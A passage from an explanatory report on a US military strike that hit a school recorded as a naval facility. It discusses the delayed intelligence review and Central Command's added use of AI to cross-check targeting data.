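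The command was also slow to share what it learned. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, 2026) cites three sources who said that leaders had not ordered the usual full intelligence review by early July, and that only a handful of officers could read the interviews with those involved. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review, and that the investigation had taken longer because the failures went back years and involved several layers. Both claims may be true, but crews still striking Iran had no access to lessons that might have helped them avoid a similar mistake. The Navy's guided debriefs, by contrast, let a crew apply what it has learned in its next exercise.

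Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Such a check could have identified the school if it compared the target record with commercial maps, recent images and analysts' notes, but not if it relied only on the official database, which listed the site as a naval facility.
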